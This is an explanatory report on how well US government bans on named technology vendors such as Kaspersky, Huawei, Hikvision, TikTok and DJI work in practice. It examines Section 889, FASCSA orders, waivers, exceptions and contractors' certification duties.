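# How well government bans on specific technology vendors hold up in practice

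## What a vendor ban prohibits and how to judge whether it works

A vendor ban is a government rule that excludes a named company's products or services, regardless of the quality of the individual product. The United States has used such bans since 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Later bans covered the Chinese telecommunications manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the drone maker DJI, the video app TikTok and, in 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic. Most of these bans apply to federal agencies and the companies that do business with them, and private citizens could, for the most part, still buy the same products.

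Governments more commonly keep out unsafe equipment with security standards, which treat every vendor alike. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a catalogue of security controls that agencies generally have to follow. *Telecommunications* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes one control that requires each agency to keep an inventory of its hardware, recording the manufacturer, model and location of every item, whether it comes from California or Shenzhen. A vendor whose product falls short of a standard can fix it and try again, but a banned vendor can't resolve the problem by fixing its product, because the objection is to the company and to whoever might give it orders.

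A 2016 episode illustrates why Congress came to want something firmer than approved-product lists. A Pentagon official told a House committee that the department's list of approved communications products contained no Huawei or ZTE equipment. The department later had to clarify that contractors could still offer unlisted products and that it could still buy them, according to *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (Gallagher, 2022), a history written for Congress. Gallagher counts the hearing among the first signs that the government had no clear picture of its own use of Huawei equipment.

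Officials most often justify vendor bans by citing the fear that a foreign state could gain access through the vendor's products. In 2017, DHS worried that Russia could exploit the access that Kaspersky's software has to the machines it protects, with or without the company's help, according to The Moscow Times (2017). By that reasoning, it hardly matters whether Kaspersky acts in good faith. The case against Huawei is similar. A 2017 Chinese law requires every organization to assist state intelligence work, and American officials concluded that Huawei would have to hand over data on request. Huawei denies this and says that none of its customers has ever suffered a major cybersecurity breach. But a clean record does little to answer fears about what a government might make the company do later.

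Inspection is also a weak safeguard. Some security experts Gallagher cites warn that the Chinese government could exploit a hidden vulnerability, and a vendor that updates its software every month can change a product after any test. DHS officials told GAO that manufacturers are also reluctant to disclose where their components come from. A ban doesn't require the government to inspect products, and it is fast, at least at the start. The Kaspersky directive gave agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. But a ban is imprecise, because it covers harmless products along with dangerous ones and misses equally dangerous products sold under another company's name.

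### Buying, using, contracting and granting

Bans differ most in what they forbid. A ban can cover agencies buying a vendor's products, agencies using them, contractors using them, or grant recipients spending grant money on them, but few bans cover all four.

Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 is the broadest of the American bans and the one with the longest record. Congress had passed a narrower ban in December 2017, which barred the Pentagon from buying Huawei or ZTE equipment for nuclear command, missile defence and the systems that keep government running in an emergency. Section 889, enacted in August 2018, applies to every executive agency and covers five companies and their subsidiaries and affiliates: Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*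 reproduces the text, which contains two main prohibitions.

Under Part A, which took effect on 13 August 2019, an agency may not buy, or renew a contract to buy, any equipment, system or service that uses covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component of any system", or as critical technology within one. Covered equipment is whatever a ban's text defines as falling under it. The purchasing rules define a "substantial or essential component" broadly, as any component that a piece of equipment, a system or a service needs to work properly.

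Part B followed on 13 August 2020 and forbids an agency to contract with a company that itself uses covered equipment in that way. According to *Section 889 Implementation*, an official leaflet for contractors, the rule applies in every sector and at every dollar amount, whether or not the equipment has anything to do with the federal work. Part B therefore covers a firm that sells office furniture to the government and runs its factory network on Huawei routers.

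Neither part forbids an agency to use what it already owns. GAO states that agencies may keep running covered equipment they bought before the prohibition took effect, so a camera bought in 2017 can stay in use.

The Kaspersky directive, by contrast, banned use. *BOD 17-01*, published by CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, told agencies to find Kaspersky-branded products on their systems and remove them. The TikTok device law of December 2022 worked in a similar way. The Office of Management and Budget's *No TikTok on Government Devices Implementation Guidance* (2023) gave agencies 30 days to remove the app and block traffic to it. The law also applied to contractors, but far less broadly than Part B does. FEDweek reported that it covered only technology that a federal contract requires the contractor to use, so an employee's own phone would normally fall outside it.

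The American Security Drone Act of 2023 covers both buying and operating listed drones, and a rule wrote it into federal contracts from 12 November 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Since 22 December 2025, contractors have also had to stop flying the listed drones when performing a federal contract, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain Compliance* (2026). The ban does not cover drones that contractors fly on other jobs.

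A ban also reaches organizations that sell nothing to the government, such as local election offices, universities and rural telephone companies, if they receive federal grants. Section 889 bars agencies from letting loan or grant funds be spent on covered equipment, and the Election Assistance Commission's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022) dates the restriction on grant recipients to 13 August 2020. Congress added a similar restriction in March 2020 for the subsidies that support telephone and internet service, and later provided $1.9 billion to replace untrusted equipment already in American networks.

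A few measures go beyond government use and restrict sales to everyone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize new models of radio-emitting equipment before anyone may sell them in the United States. It also keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk. According to the FCC, Congress directed it in 2021 to refuse authorization to equipment on that list. Models that already had authorization can stay on sale, and owners can keep what they have. The Commerce Department imposed a harsher ban on Kaspersky in 2024, barring it from selling any antivirus or cybersecurity products in the country.

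### The legal instruments

*FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten supply chain security part of the federal purchasing rules, lists most of these prohibitions in one place. Two instruments in the table below name no company in advance and are standing powers that officials can use against any supplier. The Pentagon's power is set out in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (10 U.S.C. 3252). The power to issue orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA orders) is set out in the Code's *Functions and authorities*.

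| Instrument | Date | Target | What it forbids | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding Operational Directive 17-01 | September 2017 | Kaspersky-branded products | Use by civilian agencies | CISA |
| Section 1634, defence act for fiscal 2018 | December 2017 | Kaspersky products, including components inside other companies' products | Federal contracts that involve them | *FAR Overhaul* |
| Section 889 | August 2018; Part A from August 2019, Part B and grants from August 2020 | Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision, Dahua and affiliates | Buying by agencies; contracts with companies that use the equipment; grant and loan spending | Wifcon |
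| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | August 2018; loosened December 2024 | Any supplier that officials find to be a supply chain risk | A role in contracts for national security systems | U.S. Code |
| FASCSA orders | Act of December 2018; first order September 2025 | Any supplier or product named in an order | Buying by agencies; continued use, if the order requires removal | U.S. Code |
| FCC Covered List | First list March 2021 | At first named Chinese and Russian companies; since December 2025 also whole categories of foreign-made goods | Authorization, and so sale, of new models | FCC |
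| No TikTok on Government Devices Act | December 2022; guidance rescinded August 2026 | TikTok and successor apps from its owner, ByteDance | Presence on government devices and on devices a contract requires | OMB |
| American Security Drone Act | December 2023; operating ban for contractors from December 2025 | Drone makers on a government list | Buying, operating, and spending federal funds on the drones | Wiley |

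The procedural protections a vendor gets depend heavily on which legal instrument the government uses. When Congress names a company in a statute, the company gets no formal hearing, and its main recourse is a lawsuit. Section 889 also lets the Secretary of Defense add other companies, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the FBI, if the Secretary "reasonably believes" that the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to them. The section does not give these companies a chance to reply.

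DHS acted against Kaspersky under a 2014 information security law that lets it issue compulsory directions to civilian agencies against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat (Federal Register, 2017). Kaspersky Lab (2017) complained in its lawsuit that the department had labeled its products a threat without notice or a prior chance to be heard.

The FCC bases its list on security determinations made elsewhere in government. For DJI and its competitor Autel, Congress reversed the usual burden by requiring the FCC to list both by 23 December 2025 unless a national security agency cleared them, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The day before that deadline, the commission added all foreign-made drones. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a wider turn towards "categorical, entity-neutral prohibitions", with foreign-made routers following in March 2026 and power inverters that summer.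 These entries are not strictly vendor bans, because they depend on where a product is made rather than which company makes it. DJI and Autel are an exception, because the statute would cover their drones even if they built them in the United States.

FASCSA orders follow the most extensive procedure. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, first recommends an exclusion or a removal. It must summarize its reasons and explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough. The supplier receives notice and has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Foreign ownership alone cannot justify an order. A supplier that loses has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal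 appeals court in Washington, which may examine classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

This care may help explain why the power went unused for so long. The first order came in September 2025, almost seven years after the act. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) reported that it excluded Acronis, a Swiss data protection company, from the intelligence agencies only. The National Law Review noted that the published order gave no reason.

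The Pentagon's own power under section 3252 is quicker. The Secretary of Defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress receives notice, but the statute does not require advance notice to the supplier or give it a chance to respond. If the secretary also decides to withhold the reasons, the supplier cannot contest the exclusion through a bid protest, the usual remedy for a company that loses a federal contract. Until December 2024, the secretary first needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on an intelligence risk assessment. Congress removed that requirement, and the secretary now only has to consult "procurement or other relevant officials".

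The section 3252 power also extends only to national security systems and the information technology that goes into them, which leaves out routine payroll and logistics software. The statute defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. FASCSA orders, and a related power under 41 U.S.C. 4713 that lets individual agencies exclude suppliers, use a looser definition that covers risk from "any person" and includes the extraction of data as well as sabotage. The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, an American company. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, thought that the use of section 3252 against a domestic firm was unprecedented and that the announced scope was wider than the statute allows.

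### Five measures

Five measures help to separate a ban that holds from one that exists mainly on paper.

Coverage is the share of a vendor's presence that a ban's text includes. It is the first thing to check, because a ban that covers very little is easy to obey. The Kaspersky directive left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, but the law that followed three months later included that code, down to individual components. Section 889 covers Huawei's telecommunications equipment whatever its purpose, but covers Hikvision's cameras only when they are used for public safety, to secure government facilities or critical infrastructure, or for another national security purpose.

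The next measure is how often exceptions and waivers are used. An exception is a use or product that the ban's text leaves out, so no one has to apply for it. A waiver is permission from a named official to do what the ban would otherwise forbid. Waivers create a record. Under Section 889, for example, an agency head who grants one must send Congress a full account of the covered equipment in the company's supply chain and a plan for phasing it out. Exceptions create no comparable record. A low number of waivers may therefore mean that a ban is strict, or that its exceptions already allow most of what would otherwise need a waiver.

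Detecting banned products can be difficult. Officials told GAO that there is no authoritative list of the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and that some equipment reaches agencies under another company's name, a practice known as white-labelling. An agency's report that it found no banned products is therefore reliable only if its search was thorough.

Removal can be judged against a deadline if the ban sets one, but many do not. Agencies had 30 days to remove TikTok. The Kaspersky directive gave them 90 days to start removal and then required reports every 30 days until they finished, but it set no final date. Part A of Section 889 does not require agencies to remove equipment they already own, so it sets no deadline for old Huawei routers, whether in storage or still in use.

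Durability takes the longest to measure. A court can strike a ban down, a new administration can drop it, or officials can stop enforcing it. OMB's TikTok guidance lasted about three and a half years before *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew it in August 2026, citing a Justice Department legal opinion that the app no longer fell under the law. Some bans have a built-in expiry or review. Officials must review every FASCSA order at least once a year, and the authority to issue these orders lapses at the end of 2033.

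A ban could do well on all five measures and still leave the underlying risk in place, because they track whether the government carries out its own rule, not whether foreign intelligence services collect less information. GAO notes that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has infiltrated American telecommunications and critical infrastructure since at least 2021. A ban on five manufacturers does not stop an intruder who enters through a sixth manufacturer's router. An agency that swaps Kaspersky for another antivirus program also gives the new vendor much the same access to its machines, and the ban includes no test of whether that vendor can be trusted with it.

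## Exceptions and waivers

Section 889 labels only two clauses as exceptions, but its wording leaves other things outside the ban. The biggest omission is equipment that agencies already owned, which they may keep using. The law does make this equipment harder to maintain. A Pentagon official told GAO that the department cannot renew service contracts to repair or replace its old cameras, and that the outdoor ones last about five years on average. If so, the stock of old cameras will shrink without a removal order, though a router that needs no servicing could last much longer.

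Contractors get no such allowance, because Part B depends on what a company uses today, regardless of when it bought it. An agency can therefore keep a Huawei router from 2017 and still have to turn away a supplier that uses the same model.

### What else the text lets through

The limit to critical technology and "substantial or essential" components exempts very little, because the purchasing rules define such components so broadly. A factory machine that came with an optional Huawei modem might be exempt if it runs just as well with the modem switched off, but not if it receives its instructions through the modem.

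Gallagher reports that industry associations asked Congress to clarify "uses" and "essential component". Some officials were also uneasy. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told a House committee in June 2020 that "one camera in a parking lot", six or seven levels down a supply chain, could stop a major contractor from doing business with the department. The interim rule for Part B, published a month later in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), partly addressed Lord's concern by applying the ban on use only to the company that signs the contract, but it kept the broad definition of a component.

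One of the two labelled exceptions covers telecommunications equipment that cannot route or inspect users' data. A plain antenna would normally qualify because it only carries a signal, but a router would not, because its function is to direct data.

A slight change in the wording of this exception may matter. The August 2020 contract clause, which GSA (the General Services Administration, the government's landlord and purchasing agency) attached to its leases, excepts equipment that "cannot route or redirect user data traffic or permit visibility" into that data. The September 2025 version, in the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026), has a second "cannot" before "permit". The older wording excepted only devices that lacked both abilities, but the newer wording, read literally, excepts a device that lacks either one, such as a monitor that can read traffic but cannot redirect it. The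 drafters may not have intended to change the meaning, since the explanation published with the 2020 rule already had the extra word in brackets. Even so, a contractor with such a monitor now has an argument for the exception that it lacked under the older clause.

The other labelled exception covers services that connect to somebody else's network, such as backhaul, roaming and interconnection. Backhaul links a cell tower, or another small network at the edge, to a carrier's core network. Roaming lets a phone use another carrier's network when it cannot use its own. Interconnection passes calls and data between carriers so that their customers can reach each other. An agency can therefore buy mobile service from a carrier whose customers sometimes roam onto a rural network built with Huawei parts.

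The ban probably could not have worked without this exception. American carriers are legally required to connect with one another, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out in a letter that Gallagher cites, and some of them had covered equipment. The Rural Wireless Association estimated that Section 889 would affect at least a quarter of its member carriers. The ban therefore keeps Huawei equipment out of what an agency buys, but the agency's calls may still pass through Huawei equipment on other carriers' networks.

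In 2020 the rule's drafters read this exception narrowly. It applied when an agency bought a connecting service but not when a contractor used one itself, so a contractor whose internet provider used covered equipment for backhaul needed a waiver. The 2025 text drops that distinction and lets contractors both provide and use such services. Contractors in that position no longer need a waiver, so a drop in waivers among them would reflect a wider exception rather than a stricter ban.

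Neither labelled exception covers research, so a government laboratory that wanted to buy a new Huawei router and search it for hidden weaknesses would need a waiver. The Pentagon ban of December 2017 is narrower but stricter. Gallagher notes that it has no exception for network connections or for equipment that cannot redirect data. The Secretary of Defense could only delay compliance by a year, case by case, after certifying to Congress that the department was removing the equipment. A ban this strict is easier to sustain for a few military systems than for everything the government buys.

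### Two routes to a waiver

Where no exception applied, Section 889 let the head of an agency grant a company a single waiver of up to two years. The process for Part B was laborious. A bidder that disclosed covered equipment was in effect requesting a waiver. The contracting officer then decided whether the agency needed that bidder. If so, the bidder had to justify its need for more time and provide the equipment list and phase-out plan that Congress would receive.

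The agency also had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, and confirm that the office had no information suggesting a material increase in risk. It then had to give that office and the Federal Acquisition Security Council 15 days' notice, and report to Congress within 30 days of granting the waiver. In an emergency, the agency could grant the waiver first and notify everyone afterwards.

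The drafters expected the waiver process to take at least a few weeks, and press reports that Gallagher cites put it at four to six weeks. Agencies in a hurry could choose a bidder that needed no waiver. A waiver from one agency also did little to help a company at another, because each agency made its own decisions about its contracts. The drafters considered a uniform procedure but rejected it because they thought agencies differed too much in their missions and weaknesses.

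These waivers gave a company time to replace its equipment, and the law set a date after which no agency head could extend them. That date was 13 August 2021 for Part A, according to GAO, and 13 August 2022 for Part B. Mayer Brown (2022) confirmed that autumn that the power to extend waivers had lapsed.

The Director of National Intelligence can waive either prohibition after finding that a waiver is in the national security interests of the United States. The statute sets no expiry date for this kind of waiver and doesn't require the phase-out plan or report to Congress that an agency head had to provide, although the Director can impose conditions and has done so. This has been the only way to obtain a Section 889 waiver since August 2022, when agency heads' authority to grant them ended.

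Under the current purchasing rules, bidders can still explain why they should get a waiver. A waiver can cover part of a purchase or a whole class of purchases. A contracting officer who pursues one may not award the contract until written approval arrives.

The waiver procedure for FASCSA orders, which officials can issue to exclude any supplier, is stricter on paper. The agency, rather than the company, applies to the official who issued the order. It must identify the product, give a compelling justification (for example, that the order would stop it from carrying out a critical function) and describe how it will otherwise reduce the risk. It can request a waiver for the whole agency, for a class of purchases, or only until compliance is practicable.

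### The Pentagon's temporary waiver

The Pentagon asked for a waiver of Part B on 12 August 2020, the day before the prohibition took effect. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, granted one in a memo the same day. Defense News' *Pentagon wins brief waiver from government's Huawei ban* (2020) reported that contractors, still struggling with the effects of the pandemic, had lobbied for more time. The waiver ran only until 30 September, while Ratcliffe considered a broader request. On 29 September he extended it for two years.

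The waiver covered goods and services that the intelligence office considered low-risk. The Security Industry Association's *New Compliance Deadline for Sec. 889 (a)(1)(B)* (2020) listed food, clothing, transport, maintenance services and non-electronic construction materials among them. The waiver identified these purchases by the product codes the government uses to classify what it buys.

Those categories make sense because Part B is so broad. A company that sews uniforms may well have a Huawei router in its office. Refusing to buy from that company does little to keep sensitive information from foreign intelligence services, and it could leave soldiers short of clothing. In effect, the waiver tied the ban to the sensitivity of the purchase, a limit that Congress had left out of Part B.

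Contractors had trouble finding out what the waiver covered. A law firm's note on JD Supra reported that a quick search of the Pentagon's and the intelligence director's websites did not find it. The copy that Gallagher cites is on the website of a contractors' association. In late October AGC, the construction industry's trade body, complained in *Impact on Construction Unclear* (2020) that nobody had published guidance on what counted as low-risk. That is a serious defect in a waiver that applies by category, because a builder cannot rely on it without knowing whether its own work is covered.

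The extension kept the original scope. A Pentagon spokeswoman told Inside Defense that, to her knowledge, the department was not seeking waivers for any other kind of purchase. Ratcliffe also asked the department for updates on the risks and its efforts to reduce them. The waiver expired on 30 September 2022.

### Aid work abroad

Partners of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American foreign aid agency, worked in countries where Chinese manufacturers had built much of the telephone network. According to figures Gallagher cites, some 70% of the agency's missions in Africa and 65% of those in Asia apparently relied on service providers with prohibited equipment. A charity there could replace its own router and still have no way to get online without Huawei or ZTE equipment.

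USAID set up a task force, surveyed its use of the equipment and obtained a waiver from the intelligence director. The waiver let partners keep paying for the affected phone and internet services. Like the Pentagon's waiver, it was originally due to end on 30 September 2020 and was extended to 30 September 2022.

The waiver left large gaps, according to *Section 889* (Ainsworth, 2021), which draws on interviews with Cynthia Smith of Humentum, a body that advises charities on legal and financial matters. The law let agency heads waive the ban for individual contractors but not for grants, which fund most charities. To protect grant recipients, agencies had to ask the intelligence director for a waiver. USAID and the State Department received waivers that differed in scope, but the Department of Health and Human Services, which also funds work abroad, had none.

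A charity with several funders could therefore have a waiver covering one funder's contracts but not another's. Even one contract from an agency without a waiver meant that Part B applied to all the charity's work worldwide. Smith said that some compliance officers could not be confident they were obeying the law however much they spent, because they could not trace who had made every piece of equipment. Humentum, which wanted the rules changed, put the cost of trying to comply at tens of millions of dollars across the sector. The difficulty is nonetheless real, because in some places, Smith said, there was no realistic alternative to Huawei or ZTE.

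A small charity cannot rebuild a country's phone network, so giving it two years to comply does not solve the problem. In an undated post to Humentum's members, Smith wrote that the State Department was asking for six more years and planned to pass the waiver on to its partners if the intelligence director agreed.

### The Justice Department's phones

The Justice Department holds waivers from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to buy devices covered by the ban for its own use. Officials told GAO that the department uses them on missions in countries where no other devices work with the local networks.

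It also has a memorandum with that office setting out controls for the phones. Agents may not connect the phones to the department's networks, and the department instructs them to avoid discussing sensitive operations on the phones. The ban on connecting addresses the danger GAO considers greatest, that an intruder could use a compromised device to get deeper into government systems. The instruction about conversations is weaker because it depends on the judgement of an agent in the field who may have no other phone available. The controls that officials described also don't stop the local network from recording where a phone is and whom it calls. An agent with an American-made phone would face much of that risk too, if the phone worked there.

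GAO left out the number of phones, saying that details about the equipment are sensitive or not public. Its report also omits the countries' names and the waivers' dates.

### Exceptions in the TikTok and drone laws

The TikTok device law of 2022 required the White House budget office to allow exceptions for law enforcement, national security activities and security research. Agencies had to document how they would limit the risk of each use. For example, a detective could open TikTok to trace a suspect, and a researcher could install it to see what data it collects. The budget office's guidance, while it was in force, did not let an agency exempt all of its operations.

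Section 889 has no exception for law enforcement, so the Justice Department had to persuade an outside official to approve its phones. This produced a written set of controls that auditors could later ask about. If the law had let agencies grant their own law enforcement exceptions, the department could have approved the phones itself. An internal exception is quicker, which may matter a good deal in an undercover investigation, but it leaves the decision with the office that wants the product.

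The drone laws have the longest list of exempt purposes. Congress first barred the Pentagon from buying and flying Chinese drones in December 2019, but exempted intelligence work, electronic warfare, and testing and training against hostile drones. Counter-drone work is exempt because soldiers who expect to face cheap Chinese drones need some to practise on, and engineers who build jammers need to test them on real ones.

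The American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended the ban to the rest of the government and widened the exemptions. The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and State may buy listed drones for research, testing and training in fields such as cybersecurity and counter-drone technology, and for criminal and counterterrorism investigations, if the purchase is in the national interest. Agencies may also use them for wildfire management and for search and rescue. These last exemptions reflect a judgement that crews should be able to use whatever drones they have, rather than a need to study the threat.

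The act also lets the same four departments buy a listed company's drone if it can no longer exchange data with the manufacturer, or is modified so that it can't, and if officials find no other cybersecurity risk. For those departments, the rule works more like a security standard than a vendor ban, because a change to the product can make it acceptable. Other agencies need a waiver, which requires the White House budget director's approval and notice to Congress.

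Exemptions under the drone act are also easier to trace than Section 889's exceptions. Under the Department of Energy's published purchasing text, the agency, not the contractor, decides whether an exemption applies, and the contract must say so. An auditor could in principle find these decisions by reading contracts, whereas a contractor that relies on Section 889's network exception doesn't have to file anything. However, neither the drone act nor the TikTok law requires agencies to publish how often they use the exemptions, so there is no official count to compare.

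### Whether waivers defeat a ban

The argument that waivers undermine a ban rests mainly on the Pentagon's waiver. In June 2019 the White House budget office asked Congress to delay Part B and the grant restrictions by two years, warning of a "dramatic reduction" in the number of suppliers. Days later the office told the Senate it would meet the original date because Congress had made clear that it wanted no delay. In 2020 a senator proposed an amendment postponing Part B to August 2021, and a representative proposed one postponing it to January 2022, but Congress took up neither. One official then gave the Pentagon, the government's largest buyer, a waiver that ran until September 2022 for the goods it covered, later than either amendment would have allowed.

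The Pentagon and USAID first received waivers only until the end of September 2020, and each then received a two-year extension. A contractor who saw this could reasonably have decided to wait for the next extension before replacing anything.

The Pentagon's waiver covered only purchases under the low-risk codes, and it ended on the date that Ratcliffe had set. Part B stayed in force for other purchases, where a compromised supplier could do the most harm. Without the waiver, the department would have had to drop clothing and food suppliers in the middle of a pandemic, or accept assurances that many companies were in no position to give. Smith made the same point about charities, saying that "a law that people can't figure out how to comply with" becomes "kind of meaningless". If honest compliance is impossible, people sign the form anyway or stop applying, which does not make networks safer.

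Whether a waiver ends seems to depend mostly on whether a substitute exists. An American clothing supplier can buy another router, so two years is enough. A charity in a country with only Chinese-built networks has no alternative, and neither does a Justice Department agent whose phone has to work on one of those networks. In 2026, almost seven years after Part A took effect, the department was still using its covered phones. With no phase-out in prospect, such a waiver is effectively a permanent exception, and it makes sense to judge it by how good its controls are.

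The public evidence is too thin to say how common such cases are. The 2020 cost estimate for the Part B rule states that "no data exists" on how many companies would receive waivers from agency heads or from the intelligence director. Its closest figure is a guess that 5% of contractors, about 5,140 companies, would each report covered equipment about five times a year. Agency heads had to report every waiver to Congress, but the rule did not require them to publish anything. As for the intelligence director's waivers, the public knows the dates and rough categories of the Pentagon's, the dates of USAID's, and only that the Justice Department received at least one.

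Nobody outside government can work out what share of contracts or purchases went ahead under a waiver. The available evidence suggests that waivers have weakened Section 889 less than its exceptions have. The Pentagon's waiver covered low-risk goods for about two years, while the exceptions for old equipment and for other carriers' networks apply to every agency and have no end date.

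## Contractors, subcontractors and relabelled products

Under Section 889, contractors do most of the enforcing. A company that wants federal work searches its own business for covered equipment, tells the agency what it found and reports anything it discovers later. The purchasing rules do not provide for government inspections of the company's equipment.

### What a contractor promises

Part B reaches further into a contractor's business than any other vendor ban in the purchasing rules. The newer contract text in the Department of Energy's *RFO Part 40 & 52 Model Text* (2026) groups the bans by how much of a contractor's business they cover. Kaspersky software and TikTok are among the products that a contractor may not supply or use in performing the contract, so a company could still run Kaspersky on computers that play no part in federal work. Part B is in a different group, with restrictions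 on business with Iran and Sudan.

In 2020 regulators considered extending the ban on use from the company that signs the contract to its domestic parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, according to WilmerHale's *New Rule Expands US Government Contracting Ban on Targeted Chinese Telecommunications* (2020). Many commenters objected. The contract clause in force in March 2026, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), does not include this extension. A corporate group can therefore bid through one subsidiary while a sister company keeps its Huawei routers, unless the two share a network, because the bidder then uses the routers too.

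Regulators were slow to explain what counts as "use". At a webinar in July 2020, weeks before Part B took effect, GSA could not tell contractors whether the ban covered equipment used by employees working remotely, or how it applied to cloud services and Zoom, according to an article on JD Supra (2020). A rule proposed in June 2026 would settle part of this by exempting employees' use of personal equipment, along with commercial sales, maintenance, testing services and warranty services, according to *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026). A company that repairs Huawei switches for private customers would not count as a user of them.

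A bidder tells the agency that it will not supply covered equipment under the contract and that it does not use any. Under the newer text, submitting an offer counts as making both statements, which saves honest companies some paperwork but also lets a firm certify compliance without anyone there having read them. A bidder that cannot make both statements must disclose the product, its maker and whether a compliant alternative exists.

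Contractors base these statements on a "reasonable inquiry", which the 2021 clause defines as one "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about who made or provided the covered equipment it uses. The inquiry does not require an internal or outside audit. In practice, a company would look through its purchase records, equipment lists and contracts with phone and internet providers. It would not have to open a camera to check who made the circuit board. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* notes that the June 2026 proposal would confirm that contractors don't have to gather information they do not already have.

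This limit keeps the search affordable for small companies, but it favours those with poor records. A firm that threw away its receipts may truthfully report that it found nothing, even if it has a Huawei router that a detailed equipment list would have revealed.

The older rules also had a gap. As Cassidy and colleagues point out, a contractor had to make the inquiry before stating that it did not use covered equipment, but not before promising not to supply any, although equipment installed inside an agency is surely the greater danger. The newer text and the June 2026 proposal require an inquiry for both statements.

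A contractor must report covered equipment if it finds any after winning the work, or if a subcontractor or anyone else notifies it of some. Under the 2021 clause, it has one business day to send the contract number, the supplier's name, the brand and model, and any readily available information about reducing the risk. Within ten more business days, it must describe what it had done to keep the equipment out and what else it will do. Under the newer text, it has 72 hours to make the first report but must include more detail, such as what the product does and whether a compliant substitute is available.

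### What compliance was expected to cost

GAO's *Department of Defense, General Services Administration, National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2020) reviews how regulators issued the Part B rule and lists the costs they expected contractors to bear. Contractors would have to read the rule, set up a system to track their equipment, train staff, replace any banned equipment they found and complete the certification.

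Regulators put amounts on only some of these items. They classed the rule as economically significant, which generally means it would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Their guess at how many companies would report covered equipment implies that roughly 103,000 companies would have to search for it. They also expected the government to pay more for what it bought and to be unable to meet some of its needs.

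Contractors had little time to prepare. A major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, but regulators published this one only 30 days before the effective date Congress had set. They blamed the complexity of the law and the demands of the pandemic.

### What passes down to subcontractors

The 2021 clause requires the main contractor to include the "substance" of its terms in every subcontract, including those for ordinary commercial goods, except for the paragraph containing the Part B ban on use. Subcontractors therefore must not supply covered equipment, under Part A, and must report it, but they do not have to stop using it in their own business. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* confirms that the June 2026 proposal would keep this limit.

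Suppose a company wins a contract to install security cameras in a federal office building. It buys the cameras from a reseller and pays a second company to store them in a warehouse until the building is ready. The warehouse has Hikvision cameras on its own walls.

The main contractor certifies to the agency that it will not supply covered equipment and does not use it anywhere in its business. The other two companies certify nothing to the agency. A careful main contractor would ask them for written assurances, but the clause does not require this.

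| Company | Supplying covered equipment for the contract | Using covered equipment itself | Statements and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | Forbidden | Forbidden throughout its business | Certifies to the agency when it bids; reports discoveries to the agency |
| Warehouse company | Forbidden | Allowed under the 2021 clause; less clear under the newer text | No certification to the agency; reports discoveries, normally to the main contractor |
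| Reseller | Forbidden | Allowed under the 2021 clause; less clear under the newer text | No certification to the agency; reports discoveries, normally to the main contractor |

The warehouse company can probably keep its cameras. Section 889 covers Hikvision products only for certain public safety and security purposes, which may not include protecting a private warehouse from theft. A Huawei router in the warehouse office would be covered whatever its purpose, but the company could keep that too, because under the 2021 clause the ban on use does not apply to the company.

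The main contractor may still be in breach, because Part B forbids it to use a service that itself depends on covered equipment. An agency could argue that secure storage is such a service if the warehouse could not provide it without the router or the cameras. In 2020 companies asked regulators how far they had to examine their relationships with suppliers, which suggests that the main contractor's own lawyers might not know.

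The other complication is a change in wording. The 2021 clause applies Part A to equipment that a contractor provides to the government. The newer text applies it to equipment that a contractor provides or uses "in the performance of the contract", and this paragraph does apply to subcontractors. Read literally, it would bar a warehouse company from using a Huawei router to handle the agency's order, but not to serve its other customers. The drafters may not have meant to change what Part A covers, since Wiley describes the proposed rule as keeping the distinction between providing equipment under Part A and using it under Part B.

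The reseller may sell Hikvision cameras to private customers and still supply this contract, as long as it sends the main contractor no covered cameras. If it wanted a federal contract of its own, it would have to certify that it used no covered equipment. Under the June 2026 proposal, its private sales would not count as use, but a Huawei phone system in its office would.

### Who checks the certifications

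Agencies enforced Part B unevenly at first. According to JD Supra, by October 2020 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, was asking contractors to sign certifications and add the new terms to existing contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs was not doing this and kept placing orders with companies that had not certified. The GSA office that oversees approved cloud services admitted it was still working out how to apply the rule to its contractors.

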